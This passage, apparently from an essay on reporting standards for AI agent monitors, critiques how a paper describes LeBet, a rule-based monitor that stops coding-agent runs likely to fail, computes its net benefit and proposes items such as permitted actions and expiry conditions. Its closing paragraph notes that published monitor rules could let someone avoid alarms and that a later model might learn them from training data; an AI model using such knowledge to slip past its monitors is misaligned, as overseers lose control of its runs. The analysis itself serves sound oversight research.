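| Missing data | Runs shorter than 50 steps count as not stopped | How many runs were that short, and what happened to runs that crashed |
| Model building | 5,356 candidate conditions, and 20 searches of 10,000 rounds each | Which language model proposed the conditions, and why the search used its particular error limits |
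| Full specification | All seven rules, the reference level, the stake and the limit | Text patterns that two of the rules depend on, and the code |
| Performance | Numbers of right and wrong stops, and tokens saved | Confidence intervals, AUROC and net benefit |
| Limits | The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble past ones | The effects of a small sample and of testing only one agent |

Chen and colleagues broke no rule by leaving these things out. Their paper is about a statistical method, and they call the experiment an illustration. They also specify their model more fully than most of the medical papers Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed.

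Another team still could not rebuild the monitor exactly, because the paper does not print the full patterns that two of its rules use. One rule fires when eight steps in a row contain a phrase that signals difficulty, for which the paper gives only the examples "stuck" and "confused". Another counts failed test commands, which the software also recognises by a pattern. A team that guessed these patterns could get different alarms from the same runs and would not know whether the agent or the guess was responsible.

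Calibration does not apply in the usual way, because LeBet produces an evidence score rather than a probability. But the researchers could have calculated an AUROC from the highest evidence score each run reached.

Because the paper gives the error counts, readers can work out the net benefit themselves. The monitor stopped 29 failures and 3 successes in 120 runs. If losing a success costs *w* times as much as stopping a failure saves, the net benefit is

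(29 − 3*w*) / 120,

which is positive as long as *w* is below about 9.7. Stopping every run would give (98 − 22*w*) / 120, which is higher than the monitor's net benefit when *w* is below about 3.6. So the monitor is worth using only if a lost success costs between roughly 4 and 10 times what a stopped failure saves. Below that range, it would be better not to run this agent on these tasks at all, and above it, every run should continue. With only three wrong stops, these limits are very rough, and they treat all stopped failures as equally valuable. But a buyer can learn more from them than from the headline saving of 34% of tokens.

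### A proposal: five more items for an agent's surrogate

Even a complete TRIPOD+AI report would leave out facts that an agent's overseer needs. The five items below are a new proposal and not part of any published standard.

| Proposed item | What to report | In the LeBet paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, its numerical precision and settings such as randomness | The model's name and size only |
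| Tools and instructions | The system prompt, every tool and the format of its results | Five tools appear in examples, but there is no full list or prompt |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do without asking, and what it receives when refused | Not stated |
| Known shifts | Each change tested, with its result, and each expected change not yet tested | None tested |
| Expiry conditions | The date or events after which the results no longer apply | None |

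A clinical rule does not need most of these because its users do not choose how a patient's body works, whereas a company chooses its agent's model, tools and permissions and may change any of them within hours.

Small changes to an agent's tools or permissions could break LeBet. One of its rules fires when the agent has made too few edits, and the monitor counts edits by calls to the editing tools. If a company removed those tools and let the agent change files through the command line instead, the count would stay at zero, the rule would fire at every step, and the monitor would stop every run that reached step 73, including those that would have succeeded. If the company forbids some commands and the agent gets an error message whenever it tries one, the rules that count tool errors may flag a run as failing only because its permissions are strict.

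Someone who knew which tools and permissions Chen and colleagues had used could spot such a problem before switching the monitor on, instead of discovering it from lost runs.

A validation report needs to describe any known shift itself, because simple measures of similarity can mislead. Ning and colleagues discuss a German score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest. Circulation returned in 43.8% of the German patients but only 8.2% of those in a group of Asian countries, where researchers had to adjust the score's constant. In Europe, however, the score was well calibrated in a study where the rate was 28%. It was less well calibrated for some groups of patients in two studies where the rates were 44% and 50%, much closer to the German rate. Likewise, a new agent may need a new test even if its success rate is the same as the old one's.

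An expiry condition turns the advice about when to revalidate into something a buyer can check. With invented details, it might read:

> These results apply to the March release of the agent with the tools listed above. They expire on 30 September, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the permissions, or if the success rate in the monthly sample is below 50% or above 70%.

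The date is partly arbitrary, but it forces someone to decide whether to renew the evidence. Without a date, a monitor can stay in use for years based on a single test.

Researchers already leave out many of the existing items, and they might leave out new ones too. But software can record the model version, tools, instructions and permissions automatically at the start of each run, which is not possible for most of what a medical study must report. The builders would have to write only the known shifts and expiry conditions themselves.

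Publishing a monitor's exact rules and the agent's permissions may also help someone avoid an alarm, and a later model could learn the rules from its training data. TRIPOD+AI already allows researchers to restrict access to a model if they state the restrictions. A vendor could likewise give the full details only to buyers and independent testers, and publish the test results, the known shifts and the expiry conditions.
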